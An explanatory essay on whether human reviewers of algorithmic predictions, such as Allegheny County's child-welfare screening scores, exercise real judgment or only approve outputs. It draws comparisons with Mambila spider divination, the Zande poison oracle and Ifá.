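# Do human reviewers of model predictions exercise judgment or only approve them?

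## What a review gate is and what counts as judgment

In human review of model predictions, a person checks a model's output before an institution acts on it. The output may be a risk score, a label such as "match" or "fraud", or a draft text. The person may be a social worker, a judge, a radiologist or a border officer. Governments now treat this review as a standard safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate it or give guidance on it for the public sector. Supporters expect reviewers to catch the model's mistakes and to fit the decision to the individual. Critics reply that many reviewers approve whatever the model outputs, so the institution looks careful but nobody learns anything. Both sides can be right about different offices, and telling those offices apart requires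 some definitions.

### A report reaches the hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs one of the best-documented examples. Its child-welfare hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. This statistical model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years of a report of abuse or neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

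Suppose a neighbour rings to say that two small children are often alone in the evenings. A call worker records the allegation, looks the family up in the county's records and runs the tool, which uses hundreds of facts about the people on the report to produce a whole-number score from 1 to 20. This family scores 19. Under the rules that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova describe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory screen-in" label on the report, which made an investigation the default. The worker has doubts because the family's earlier reports all concern an adult who has since moved out, and the neighbour turns out to be guessing about the hours. She can close the report without a visit only if her supervisor approves. The supervisor reads the file and decides before any investigator contacts the family.

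A review gate is a step at which a person must approve, change or reject a model's output before it takes effect. At the hotline's review gate, one person could agree with a high score, but disagreeing took two. The county has since changed the rules so that the software fills in a decision for some of the highest and lowest scores, and supervisors can override those decisions in either direction.

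"Review gate" is a narrower term than the familiar "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that a typical definition of the latter requires only human input "at some level", which is too vague to assure anyone of oversight. An engineer who picks the training data is in the loop by that definition, but she does not review the model's predictions.

### Three questions about one signature

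People who ask whether the worker and her supervisor exercised judgment usually want to know several things at once. They may want to know whether the decision responds to evidence other than the output, so that a different file with the same score could have led to a different decision. They may want to know whether the reviewer assessed the case independently, without having seen the output. Or they may want to know whether the final decisions are right more often than the model's outputs would have been alone.

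A software fault at the hotline allowed an unusually direct test of responsiveness. After the launch, some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have sent investigators at the same rate for all reports with the same displayed score. Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low, against about 30% of the others. They also sent one for 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but for only 57% of the labelled reports that a correct score would not have labelled. Something besides the displayed score influenced them, presumably the call itself and the county's records, which still held the right history. De-Arteaga and colleagues add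 that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, an advantage that later recruits would lack.

Their assessments were still not independent, because the workers saw the score first and it influenced them. Among reports that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But the investigator who visits the family never sees the score, and neither does any later caseworker, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They therefore assess the family independently of the score, although it helped select which families they meet.

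In this report, independent judgment means an assessment that responds to evidence other than the model's output and that the reviewer formed without seeing that output. Ceremonial review means that the final decision follows the output regardless of other evidence, so approval adds legitimacy but no information. The hotline workers fit neither description, because they saw the score while judging, as many reviewers do, and gave it weight without simply following it.

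Error is the hardest of these matters to settle, because the corrected score is only the model's estimate, not the truth about a family. Among investigated hotline reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted the family for services in more than half of the cases where the score was understated, and in 15% of the rest. The workers seem to have departed from the score in the right direction, but nobody investigated the reports they closed, so the data don't show their mistakes there.

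Randomised trials are of limited help in evaluating a review gate because they tend to vary whether workers see a score, not whether workers review it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether child-protection teams could consult a similar score, and found 21% fewer injury hospitalisations among children whose reports came with access to it. Evaluating a gate instead requires comparing workers who have the score with the score alone. The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated that comparison indirectly and concluded that workers with the score probably beat a rule based only on the score.

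In some fields, nobody can say which decisions were errors. College admissions is one, because officers weigh several aims that can't be measured on a common scale. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, therefore measure algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much a decision changes when the reviewer sees a more favourable rather than a less favourable score for the same person. This measure does not depend on whether the decision is correct. Low sensitivity rules out blind deference to the score, but it does not prove good judgment, since an admissions officer who decided by tossing a coin would have a sensitivity of zero.

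An agreement count does not show whether a reviewer exercises judgment, although it is often the only figure an institution has. If a model is right 99% of the time, a flawless reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer who never opens the files approves all 1,000. They differ on only ten files, and in a month when the model made no mistakes they would not differ at all. Agreement also does not show that the reviewer copied the model, since two people who separately add up the same column should get the same total. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes the general point that when most outputs of a deployed system pass unchanged, the cause may be a strong model or a review that is only a formality.

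### What overriding does to accuracy

Three rates describe what a reviewer does at the gate. The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they override, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they override. When the decision is a plain yes or no, overriding a wrong output makes it right and overriding a correct one makes it wrong. If the model errs at rate e, then:

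change in accuracy = e × catch rate − (1 − e) × false override rate

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and three people review its outputs. The first overrides 30 outputs at random, so on average three of them are errors. The second also overrides 30 but is good at picking out the errors. The third approves everything.

| Reviewer | Outputs overridden | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Catch rate | False override rate | Final accuracy |
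|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 3 | 27 | 3% | 3% | 87.6% |
| Selective | 30 | 24 | 6 | 24% | 0.7% | 91.8% |
| Approves all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The random and the selective reviewer both override 3% of predictions, but the selective reviewer improves the results and the random one makes them worse. A reviewer who approves everything adds nothing, but still does better than one who overrides at random for show. If an institution required a minimum number of overrides, reviewers who had been approving everything could easily start overriding at random, and their empty review would become harmful.

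Review raises accuracy only when the catch rate is more than (1 − e)/e times the false override rate, where e is the model's error rate. This factor is 9 for a model that errs 10% of the time and 99 for one that errs 1% of the time. If a reviewer catches half of the second model's errors, they must wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 of its correct outputs, or accuracy falls.

Independence alone does not meet this standard. Suppose a reviewer never looks at the model's output, is right on 90% of files, makes mistakes that are unrelated to the model's, and always replaces the model's answer with her own. She corrects 90 of the model's 100 errors but spoils 90 of its 900 correct outputs, so accuracy is unchanged. A reviewer who always substitutes her own answer produces her own accuracy, whatever the model's. To be more accurate than both the model and her own unaided answers, she has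 to know when to leave an output alone, which means she must eventually look at it, so the goal of fewer errors conflicts with the goal of independence.

Measured rates suggest that the bar is high in practice. In a lie detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy, but their own final judgments were 76% accurate. By the formula, they must have overridden between about 16% of the model's correct predictions, if they caught none of its errors, and about 27%, if they caught all of them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges override the algorithm frequently and that only a subset of them outperform it.

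Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured both rates directly in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs that commercial algorithms had scored as the same person, without revealing the algorithms' decisions. With "not sure" counted as a rejection, the volunteers rejected about 91% of the false matches at the loosest security setting and 79% at the strictest. They also rejected a third of the true matches, so their rejection rate for false matches was less than three times their rate for true ones. If one match in ten were false, review at these rates would reduce accuracy from 90% to below 70%. It would improve accuracy only where more than a quarter of the matches were false. Reviewers of ordinary files would probably reject far fewer true matches, because the researchers chose especially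 difficult pairs, and three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have tilted the answers towards "different".

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of an AI system as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from their readiness to reject. The usual measure of that ability, d′, is z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for the random reviewer in the table and about 1.8 for both the selective reviewer and the volunteers at the loosest setting. Although they discriminate equally well, the selective reviewer improves a model with 10% errors and the volunteers would damage it, because he rejects only when he is nearly sure and they reject on slight doubt. Better training would help such volunteers,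 but so would an instruction to reject less.

The volunteers' catch rate also fell as the security setting rose. A stricter setting removes the easy errors and leaves the pairs that do look alike. Where this pattern holds, improving the model makes the reviewer's job harder, because it raises the required factor and leaves errors that are harder to see.

The e in the formula is the error rate among the outputs that reach the reviewer, which can differ greatly from the rate on the system's specification sheet. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, and a police force compares one photograph with a million others. The force should expect about ten false matches and, if each person appears only once in the million, at most one true match. More than nine in ten of the matches the reviewer sees are wrong, so even a poor reviewer would do better than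 approving them all.

So far every mistake has counted equally. If missing an error does more harm than spoiling a correct output, the required factor shrinks in proportion. For a model that errs 10% of the time, the factor falls from 9 to 1 when a missed error is nine times as harmful, and even a random reviewer breaks even. If spoiling a correct output is nine times as harmful instead, the factor rises to 81. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a case in which language models, not people, audited other systems' work. Across 1,000 items, half of them flawed, giving the auditors a detailed record of how each answer was produced led to 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms. The record was worth having only if a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

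A single weight rarely suits a whole gate, because the harm from each kind of mistake depends on whether the score is high or low. When a hotline report has a high score, overriding a correct output may leave a child in danger, while approving a wrong one sends an investigator to a family that did not need a visit. When the score is low, approving a wrong output may leave the child in danger. A supervisor who cares most about not overlooking children in danger should therefore be more willing to override low scores than high ones.

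To use the formula, an institution has to know which outputs were wrong. It can get the override rate from its own logs, but the other two rates depend on the correct answer for each case, which may not be known for years, if ever. One way around this is to plant known mistakes among real cases and see whether reviewers catch them. Kasneci and Kasneci include the detection of these seeded errors among their proposed indicators of oversight.

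### Making a decision acceptable

Accuracy is only one reason to put a person at a review gate. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want that person to fill, including correcting the system, giving affected people reasons they can accept or contest, bearing liability, and serving as proof that somebody did something about the risks of automation. They suspect that many people now in the loop fill this last role, a "stand-in" role that a reviewer can perform without changing any decision.

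A review gate can improve a decision by making it more likely to be right, and it can legitimate a decision by making people accept it and giving them someone who answers for it. Legitimation is not fraudulent in itself. A parent facing an investigation has good reason to want a person who can explain the decision and take an objection seriously, even if that person agrees with the model every time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as meant to "support, not replace, professional judgment". This reassures the public, and the fault of 2016 and 2017 gave some evidence that the reassurance was fair.

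A review gate can both catch errors and satisfy a demand for human involvement, but it may do one better than the other. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that accused claimants of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its findings were wrong where no person took part and 44% where a person reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the reviewers' effect, but it is large enough to suggest that they had some. Even so, reviewers let many false accusations through. After a lawsuit, the state promised human involvement in every fraud finding, which answers the complaint about automation but doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch any particular share of the errors.

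Green thinks that human oversight usually legitimates an algorithm without improving decisions. He reads the evidence as showing that people override algorithms badly, so a rule that requires oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame to the staff who operate it. He cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face match. The companies behind the technology blamed the operators, and the police chief later blamed poor investigative work, although the chief and the vendors had chosen to put the system into use. The hotline data count against the most general form of his claim about improvement. His point about blame would hold even if reviewers caught nearly every error, because the reviewer who signs off is easier to identify than the official who bought the model.

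Diviners have done similar work for much longer. A diviner casts shells or lays out cards, reads the result, and gives a client an answer about an illness, a theft or a marriage. Like the supervisor at the hotline, the diviner stands between a source that the client cannot inspect and a decision that the client has to live with. Anthropologists have studied this work closely enough to ask why clients accept the verdict and how much interpretive latitude the diviner has, meaning how freely the person who reads an oracle or a model's output can choose what it means. The comparison is limited because a good model's output carries information about the case, so approving all of it can be sensible, while the fall of the shells carries none. But this difference also makes diviners instructive, because any knowledge of the client's troubles in the answer came from a person, and any extra trust the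 client has in the answer because it came from the shells is due to the procedure.

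## Fieldwork on how freely diviners read an oracle

Several peoples in southern Cameroon put questions to spiders that live in burrows. They almost certainly learned the technique from a single source, but their diviners differ greatly in how freely they interpret the results. In *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'* (1993), the anthropologist David Zeitlyn compares two of these peoples, the Mambila and the Banen. He watched Mambila diviners at work and found that they follow fixed rules. Banen diviners, who live further south, have to supply much more of the answer themselves. For the Banen, Zeitlyn relies on the ethnographer Idelette Dugast, who worked among them from the mid-1930s to the late 1950s.

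### A pot, a stick and a stone

A Mambila diviner works beside a burrow, which more often houses a land crab than a spider. He clears the ground, covers the hole with an old pot whose base has been knocked out, and puts a lid on the pot. He places a stick inside the pot to the left of the hole and a stone to the right. He stacks leaf cards, which bear symbols, opposite the hole and lays two cards across it.

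He then taps the pot and states his question as a choice. For example, the crab is to take the stick if witchcraft has caused a child's illness, and the stone if it has not. Sometimes the second option is only "divine further", which implies that something evil remains to be found. He covers the pot and leaves for ten or fifteen minutes, often to ask another question at another pot. The crab comes out of its hole and pushes the cards about.

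When the diviner returns, he looks at where the two cards have gone. A card on or near the stick selects the stick. But each card has a pointed end, and a card that lies on the stick while pointing at the stone selects the stone. If one card selects the stick and the other the stone, diviners usually reject the result as "saying nothing". A card in the hole is a bad sign and may foretell a death.

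The symbols would allow a much looser reading, since Mambila diviners could use them to tell almost any story about a client. A single palm tree means trouble connected with palms, a doubled one means good from them, and the largest set in use had 76 cards. In an interview by Feuchtwang (2020), *David Zeitlyn on his book, Mambila Divination*, Zeitlyn says that diviners will happily explain these meanings but hardly refer to them in actual consultations. A symbol counts only when the crab pushes a card into the stack.

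The rules still leave diviners some discretion. One diviner ignored where a card pointed and looked at whether it had turned over. If an unturned card lay on the stick and pointed at the stone, he and most of his colleagues would read opposite answers. Diviners also often ignore extra details, such as a card that points out of the pot, when the main answer is already the one the client prefers.

### Testing the pot

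Diviners routinely ask the same question again in the same pot with the stick and the stone swapped. If the crab always pushes the cards to the left, they land by the stick the first time and by the stone the second, so the answers conflict and the diviners can reject them.

They also ask questions to which they know the answer, such as "Am I here?" or "Will I eat maize porridge today?" Learners practise on these. Experienced diviners use them about once a month, a few days after giving the animals a special porridge that the diviners believe kills untruthful spiders. They abandon a pot that keeps getting the test questions wrong and contradicting the other pots. This resembles testing human reviewers with seeded errors, except that the Mambila are testing the device.

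Neither check can show that a crab's movements carry information. If the crab moves the cards at random, with both answers equally likely, its answers before and after the swap will agree half the time. It will pass two known-answer questions one time in four, and five of them one time in 32. A diviner who starts with many pots and drops the failures will end up with pots that have good records, even if all their answers are random. The swap does remove any bias towards one side. It also makes the answer appear to depend on the question, which Zeitlyn thinks the diviners require.

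The Mambila have no comparable remedy for their vine method. People can blame the operator for a wrong answer from the vine, because the operator can steer the result by hand. Nobody touches the cards while the crab moves them, so a wrong answer from the crab casts doubt on the pot.

### One question overnight

A Banen diviner asks one question in the evening and reads the result the next morning. Narrowing down the cause of an illness through a series of small questions could take weeks, so he asks one large question instead. In the example Dugast recorded, the diviner asks the spider all at once whether a man will survive the year, whether troubles or a bad fate await him, whether his enemies want to kill him and whether he will overcome them this month.

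The equipment suits a broad question. The diviner lays four notched batons over the hole (a good male, a good female, a bad male and a bad female) and sets eight stones around the hole to stand for different people. He also has 84 cards, 33 of which refer to plants or animals that he may use in treatments. In the morning he reads the batons for the general answer and then the cards for details, such as the ingredients of a medicine. One arrangement of the batons means the client must avoid crossroads that day, because the diviner "has seen a corpse" there.

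Four batons can lie in 24 different orders, and each can be face up or turned over, which gives 384 patterns, not counting how far a baton has moved or where the cards have ended up. Dugast recorded meanings for only a few of these patterns. The diviner therefore seems to have wide latitude to decide which part of the pattern applies to which part of the question, and whose stone matters most.

Banen diviners may have had less latitude than Dugast's record suggests, because they may have had rules that she did not write down. She also reports that they often could not interpret a pattern and asked again the next night, which they would not have needed to do if they had been free to say anything.

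### Which readings count in court

The Mambila use spider divination as the main evidence against people accused of witchcraft. Two respected diviners with no personal stake must perform it, and the chief's court relies on their result. The chief can then refer the accused to the national courts, which can imprison people for witchcraft. The diviners testify there for the prosecution. Sentences ran from six months to ten years. Several people from Somié, the village where Zeitlyn worked, spent more than a year in custody before a court acquitted them.

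Banen courts do not accept spider divination as evidence. It may lead to an accusation, but the accused then either undergoes an ordeal or swears an oath while holding a tortoise, which the Banen believe is fatal to liars.

Zeitlyn attributes the difference to technique. Overnight consultation forces the diviner to ask general questions, which produce vague answers, so he has to interpret more to reach a definite one. An opponent can then accuse him of bias or manipulation, which makes the result a poor basis for a public judgment. The Mambila diviner asks many narrow questions in quick succession and reads each answer by rules that most adult men know. Zeitlyn told Feuchtwang that other diviners can dismiss a diviner's opinion as worthless if he has broken the procedure. Because the crab moves the cards, the diviner can also present himself as merely reporting the verdict, which Boyer calls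 ostensive detachment.

The two societies also differ in how much their elders need an oracle's authority. Banen elders head lineages, and their seniority gives them authority to settle disputes. The Mambila have no lineages, so their elders have more reason to appeal to an outside authority.

Zeitlyn doubts that he has shown a cause. He tests his account against the philosopher Jon Elster's criteria for a functional explanation. One criterion is that the effect must help sustain the cause, which here would mean that use in court keeps the readings rule-bound. He finds this plausible, since the senior men who divine also discuss and decide the court cases, but he is "sceptical of the suggestion" and unsure what data would settle it. He instead makes a weaker claim, that the Mambila style looks objective and so does not invite charges of manipulation in court. Nearly three decades later, in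 *Divination and Ontologies*, Zeitlyn (2021) still calls forms of divination only "consistent with" their social functions. He thinks these functions can rule out some forms but can't explain why a particular form exists.

The caution is justified, because the Banen and the Mambila differ in all three respects: their lineages, their chiefs and the pace of their questions. The Bamiléké, neighbours of the Banen, also fit the pattern. Their diviners agree with one another less than Mambila diviners do, and their courts do not use the spider's results as evidence. But they also have lineages and chiefdoms, so their case does not help separate the possible causes.

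Whatever the cause, the court gets a reading that another person can check. The verdict can still be wrong, since an innocent woman can be sent to prison even when two honest diviners agree on where a card lies.

### The Zande poison oracle

The Azande of southern Sudan had an oracle with similarly narrow answers and legal authority. E. E. Evans-Pritchard did fieldwork among them in the late 1920s. His *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005), the Portuguese edition of a study first published in 1937, describes how they consulted *benge*, a poison made from a forest creeper. An operator squeezes the poison into a young chicken's beak. A questioner sits a few metres away and puts the case to the poison, sometimes for five or ten minutes. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a photograph from 1927, shows the operator sitting with folded arms while the questioner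 speaks.

The questioner tells the poison to kill the bird if, say, a certain man has committed adultery, and to spare it if he has not. The questioner then repeats the test on a second bird with the meanings of death and survival reversed, so the verdict is confirmed only if one bird dies and the other lives.

The table shows the four possible results. The last column applies if each bird dies with probability p, independently of the other, and the man's guilt does not affect the birds.

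| First bird | Second bird | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty | p(1 − p) |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent | (1 − p)p |
| Dies | Dies | None | p² |
| Lives | Lives | None | (1 − p)² |

"Guilty" and "innocent" verdicts are equally likely, however strong the poison. If a strong batch kills 80% of birds, a single test would convict 80% of the accused, guilty or not. With the second bird, the procedure convicts 16%, clears 16% and reaches no verdict on the other 68%. Like the Mambila swap, the second test removes the device's bias without adding any information about the case.

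On these assumptions, the results from the two birds should contradict each other at least half the time. Evans-Pritchard observed contradictions in practically half of all double tests. In the two sessions he describes bird by bird, 8 of the 16 birds given the poison died.

The Azande tested for a bad batch of poison by telling it to kill the bird if the speaker was going to pierce the moon with his spears that day. If the bird died, they concluded the poison was corrupt. The test catches a poison that kills every bird, but it would often miss one that kills at random.

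In legal disputes, the king's oracle was the final authority. Under King Gbudwe, who died in 1905, a case could go from a provincial governor's oracle to the king's, which could declare the earlier verdict false. Both oracles used the same poison, though the king's servants guarded his more carefully. Evans-Pritchard argues that without a final authority, each side could have produced its own verdict and nobody could have decided between them. An appeal could therefore end a dispute even though the king's oracle had no better information. Evans-Pritchard had to rely on what people told him about the king's court, because colonial courts had stopped accepting the oracle as evidence by the time of his fieldwork.

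Zeitlyn thinks it is no coincidence that a politically important oracle gave yes-or-no answers and was hard for its operator to manipulate. Evans-Pritchard saw no sign of cheating. The operators were often boys of 12 to 16 who worked in full view of the interested parties, and they seemed to know no more than he did about what the result would be.

But adults found legitimate ways to favour the result they wanted. They liked to get a good answer from the first bird and postpone the second test for as long as possible. A man could begin paying bridewealth to his fiancée's father after one test and wait months to confirm the result. Custom also allowed him some freedom over the order of his questions and the number of doses. He could then qualify an answer by interpreting how the bird had reacted before it died or recovered.

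### Ifá and the software that casts it

In Ifá, the divination system of the Yorùbá of West Africa, the diviner follows a strict procedure to obtain a figure but has much more freedom in applying it to the client. He manipulates his instruments to obtain one of 256 figures, each a pair drawn from 16 basic signs. Each figure has its own body of verses. The verses number in the thousands altogether, and each tells of an earlier diviner, the client who consulted him and what became of that client (Barber, 2005, *Ifá divination corpus, the*). The diviner recites one or more of the figure's verses and interprets them.

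The client helps choose the verse. In the traditional form, he whispers his problem to a coin or to the instruments and does not explain it to the priest. The priest casts a figure at random and recites its verses until the client hears a story that resembles his own trouble and stops the priest. They then work out together what the story means for the client.

Diviners can have plenty of freedom even when an oracle has few possible signs. *Divination* (Espírito Santo, 2019) describes the Kalanga diviners of Botswana, who throw four two-sided pieces of ivory. Only 16 combinations are possible, fewer than in Ifá, and most people know their plain meanings. The anthropologist Richard Werbner found that the diviner strings these meanings together with riddles and metaphors and fits them to what he knows of the client's circumstances.

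Phone applications can now cast an Ifá figure and display its verses. Researchers demonstrated such software to seven experienced priests in south-western Nigeria and asked their opinion. All seven said it could not replace them, though most were willing to use it as a supplement. The strongest critic called its developers fraudulent. Several objections concerned what happens after the casting, and one priest asked who would supervise the sacrifice if someone divined on a computer. The priests also expected the software to lead to more quacks, who could read the verses from a screen and interpret them as they wished.

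The priests' livelihoods gave them a reason to say this, and none had divined with the software himself. Their answers are better evidence of where priests think their skill lies than of what clients lose. Casting never required judgment about the client, so automating it removes little judgment. But a user who consults the application alone has to decide which verse applies to him, with no one to question his choice.

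There is little direct observation to check the priests' account against. Zeitlyn complained in *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* (1990) that scholars had recorded Ifá's mathematics and verses in detail but had hardly studied what happens in a consultation.

### What the diviner still decides

Even where rules fix how to read each answer, someone has to choose the questions and decide what a series of answers means. The same article describes a Mambila consultation from January 1987, in which a man named Wong consulted Bi, an elder and accomplished diviner, about his daughter, who had malaria. Over six hours they asked 42 questions, mainly to find out whether witchcraft had caused the illness and whether a *sua*, a ritual oath that protects against witchcraft, would be enough to keep the child safe.

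Late in the session, one answer favoured the oath over other treatments, and the next indicated that the oath would not end the trouble. The men inferred that a witch must be involved, not that the crab was unreliable, and asked whether the witch was a man or a woman. When the answer was a woman, they connected it with a quarrel Wong's wife had with one of his female relatives over a field, without asking another question to test the connection. They then asked whether someone had buried harmful substances that the oath would not neutralise. Two more answers pointed to the oath, so they accepted it and disregarded the contradictory answers.

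Wong and Bi already knew about the field and could not have learned about it from the cards. The contradiction prompted them to use that knowledge. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, they used evidence other than the output but did not judge independently of it.

Zeitlyn rejects the cynical view that the session was "an empty validating act", in which the men kept asking until they got the oath, a standard response to many problems. He is sure that the participants would have admitted that the oath was a likely result, but he argues that they believed in what they were doing and that the cynical view ignores their reasoning. Their sincerity does not rule out the cynical view, since people can sincerely arrive at the conclusion they expected. Better evidence against it is that the contradiction made them consider buried substances, which they had not done before. Settling the matter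 would require knowing how often contradictory answers lead diviners to a treatment that they did not expect.

If the cynic is right, the session failed differently from ceremonial review, because the participants reached the conclusion they expected whatever the output was. A model's reviewer could do the same by adjusting the inputs and rerunning the model until it gave the prediction he expected.

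Yes-or-no answers do little to prevent this kind of interpretation. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited American students to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions over an intercom. The answers followed the same predetermined random sequence for every student, yet the students found advice in them. When answers conflicted, the students assumed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or that they had phrased the question badly. After one physics student was told that he should not change his subject and, eight questions later, that he would not get a degree, he asked whether the counsellor was still there.

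The Azande handled contradictions in much the same way. In one session that Evans-Pritchard recorded, a man named Bamina wanted to know whether he would die if he moved to another settlement. The first bird survived, which meant he would not die. The second bird also survived, which contradicted that answer. One man suggested the oracle was tired, like a chief who has heard cases for hours. Another thought it had foreseen a serious misfortune short of death and was warning Bamina in the only way it could. The group took the results as a bad omen and began to discuss who might be threatening him.

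Mambila diviners can instead reject an unclear pattern as uninformative, but Zeitlyn suspects that experts do so less often than beginners, because they have learned from past cases how to interpret difficult ones. If so, experience gives diviners more freedom in how they read a pattern, and nobody can tell from the pattern alone whether they have become more perceptive or only more inventive.

The wording of a question can also rule out some answers in advance. A Zande husband named Mekana asked whether the bad influence on his wife came from his own home or from her grandfather's. Evans-Pritchard calls this an unusual and perhaps incorrect way to ask, since it left out every other household. Mekana was already certain it was one of the two. The birds' deaths and survivals could point to either home or contradict each other, but they could not point to a third home.

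The Azande also tend to avoid questions whose answers experience could easily refute. They do not ask whether a man will kill an antelope if he hunts tomorrow, but they do ask whether he will die if he builds his house in a certain place. If the answer is yes, he builds elsewhere and never finds out whether the oracle was right. Predictions about the reports that Allegheny County's hotline workers close are similarly hard to check.

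Rulers have also barred people from putting questions to the oracle. In the Bamoun kingdom of western Cameroon, an old law made consulting the spider punishable by death. Zeitlyn explains that divination could reveal the ruler's health, which was a state secret. King Njoya later repealed the law.

Mambila clients and diviners choose to leave some questions unasked. When Zeitlyn interviewed people about crises in their lives, he found that even diviners had often been reluctant to divine, and more people than he expected said they had tried divination, disliked the answers and given it up. Most questions in the more than 600 consultations he collected were about immediate problems, such as whether to build a house this year or wait. During one consultation, as they discussed illness while waiting for spiders to emerge, a senior diviner told Zeitlyn firmly that one does not ask, "Will this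 person die?" The diviner believed that divination does not lie, so a patient whose death it had foretold would certainly die. He thought the patient might still recover as long as nobody asked.

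## Fieldwork on why verdicts persuade and how clients test diviners

A spider cannot know whether a patient will die, so the senior Mambila diviner's faith in its answer needs explaining. Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, attributes such faith to what people see during a consultation, where the answer does not seem to come from the diviner. Other anthropologists think that clients believe for different reasons, or that they care less about truth than about getting a decision. Clients can also be wary, and some of their precautions resemble those used in blind trials.

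### A statement without an author

Boyer's argument starts from ordinary conversation. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and others can mislead them by accident or on purpose. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against this. Mercier (2020) writes in *Oaths, Ordeals, and Lie Detectors* that one task of these mechanisms is to keep track of who said what. Listeners can then discount a statement whose author stands to gain from it. When a man accuses his rival of bewitching his child, for example, the neighbours also consider the rivalry when they judge the accusation.

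Ostensive detachment protects the diviner from the same suspicion, because he visibly leaves the verdict to the crab or the poison. A spirit can take the place of a device. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, mediums speak the messages, but these "do not originate with them". Boyer argues that people who watch such a demonstration spontaneously assume that nobody's intentions or interests have shaped the verdict, or at least that they are less likely to have shaped it than other statements. People therefore don't discount the verdict as they usually would, and he thinks this is enough to give it an advantage over other sources of information.

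Some invented figures show how large the advantage can be. Suppose a jealous neighbour would accuse a man of theft 90% of the time if he were guilty and 80% of the time if he were innocent. A listener who first thought the man's guilt 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 53% after hearing her accusation. If the same listener thinks that an oracle accuses 70% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent, its accusation alone should raise the estimate from 50% to 70%.

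But the listener also has to believe that the oracle accuses the guilty more often than the innocent. Nobody chooses how a tossed coin lands, but few people would let one name a thief, because it would accuse half of the guilty and half of the innocent. An oracle's detachment removes one reason to distrust it, but something else has to convince people that the crab or the poison responds to the question.

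Boyer also asks why many small societies require divination for important collective decisions. Naming the person responsible for a misfortune benefits some people and harms others, so any human accuser looks partial. A verdict that looks impartial gives everyone a focal point, a version of events that each person can accept because they expect the others to accept it too. Boyer says that almost all participants lose very little by coordinating this way. The exception is presumably the person the verdict names. Mercier and Boyer (2021), in *Truth-making institutions*, extend the account to oaths, ordeals, judicial torture and trial by jury, and add that individuals can use all of these to recruit support for their own side.

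Detachment can also protect the client. Zeitlyn points out that clients can deny responsibility for their decisions by saying they were "just following orders". A man who sends his wife's relatives away on the oracle's advice need not admit he wanted them gone. Boyer's later *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion* similarly argues that politicians invoke "the science" as diviners invoke entrails, to offload responsibility and make a choice look inevitable.

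### Digging under the floor

The Nuosu of south-western China, the largest group within the official Yi minority, have a form of divination that puts the diviner under particular suspicion. *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025) describes it from fieldwork in Meigu county between 2019 and 2022. The Nuosu cremate their dead and believe that a relative's teeth, fingernails or charcoal can return to a house, hide underground and make the family ill. A diviner has to find the remains. He has no cards or bubbles to read, so the family has only his claim to know where to dig.

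The diviner indicates the place from a distance, by throwing a knife or a bowl at it or pointing with a long stick. Many diviners told Hong and Henrich that they do this so that no one can accuse them of planting the remains. The diviner stays out of the search for the same reason. The family and their neighbours dig, nowadays sometimes through concrete with an electric drill, and pick through the rubble.

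These precautions make it hard for him to plant anything, but they don't show that he knew where to look. The diggers usually find something, most often burnt charcoal, which is unsurprising in houses where people used to cook over fires on an earth floor. The Nuosu know this, so they are more impressed by a diviner who locates human remains. They are considering how likely the find would have been without special knowledge, which can't be judged from detachment.

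### Information or a decision

Boyer assumes that clients care whether a verdict is accurate. Many anthropologists have explained divination in other ways. Park argued in 1963 that it can make a private choice publicly acceptable. Hong (2025), in *Divination: A Cognitive Perspective*, summarises Park's example of a man choosing a site for a house. The site determines whether he stays near his kin or leaves them, so a free choice could easily offend them. If divination selects the site, the decision no longer looks personal, and there is less to quarrel about.

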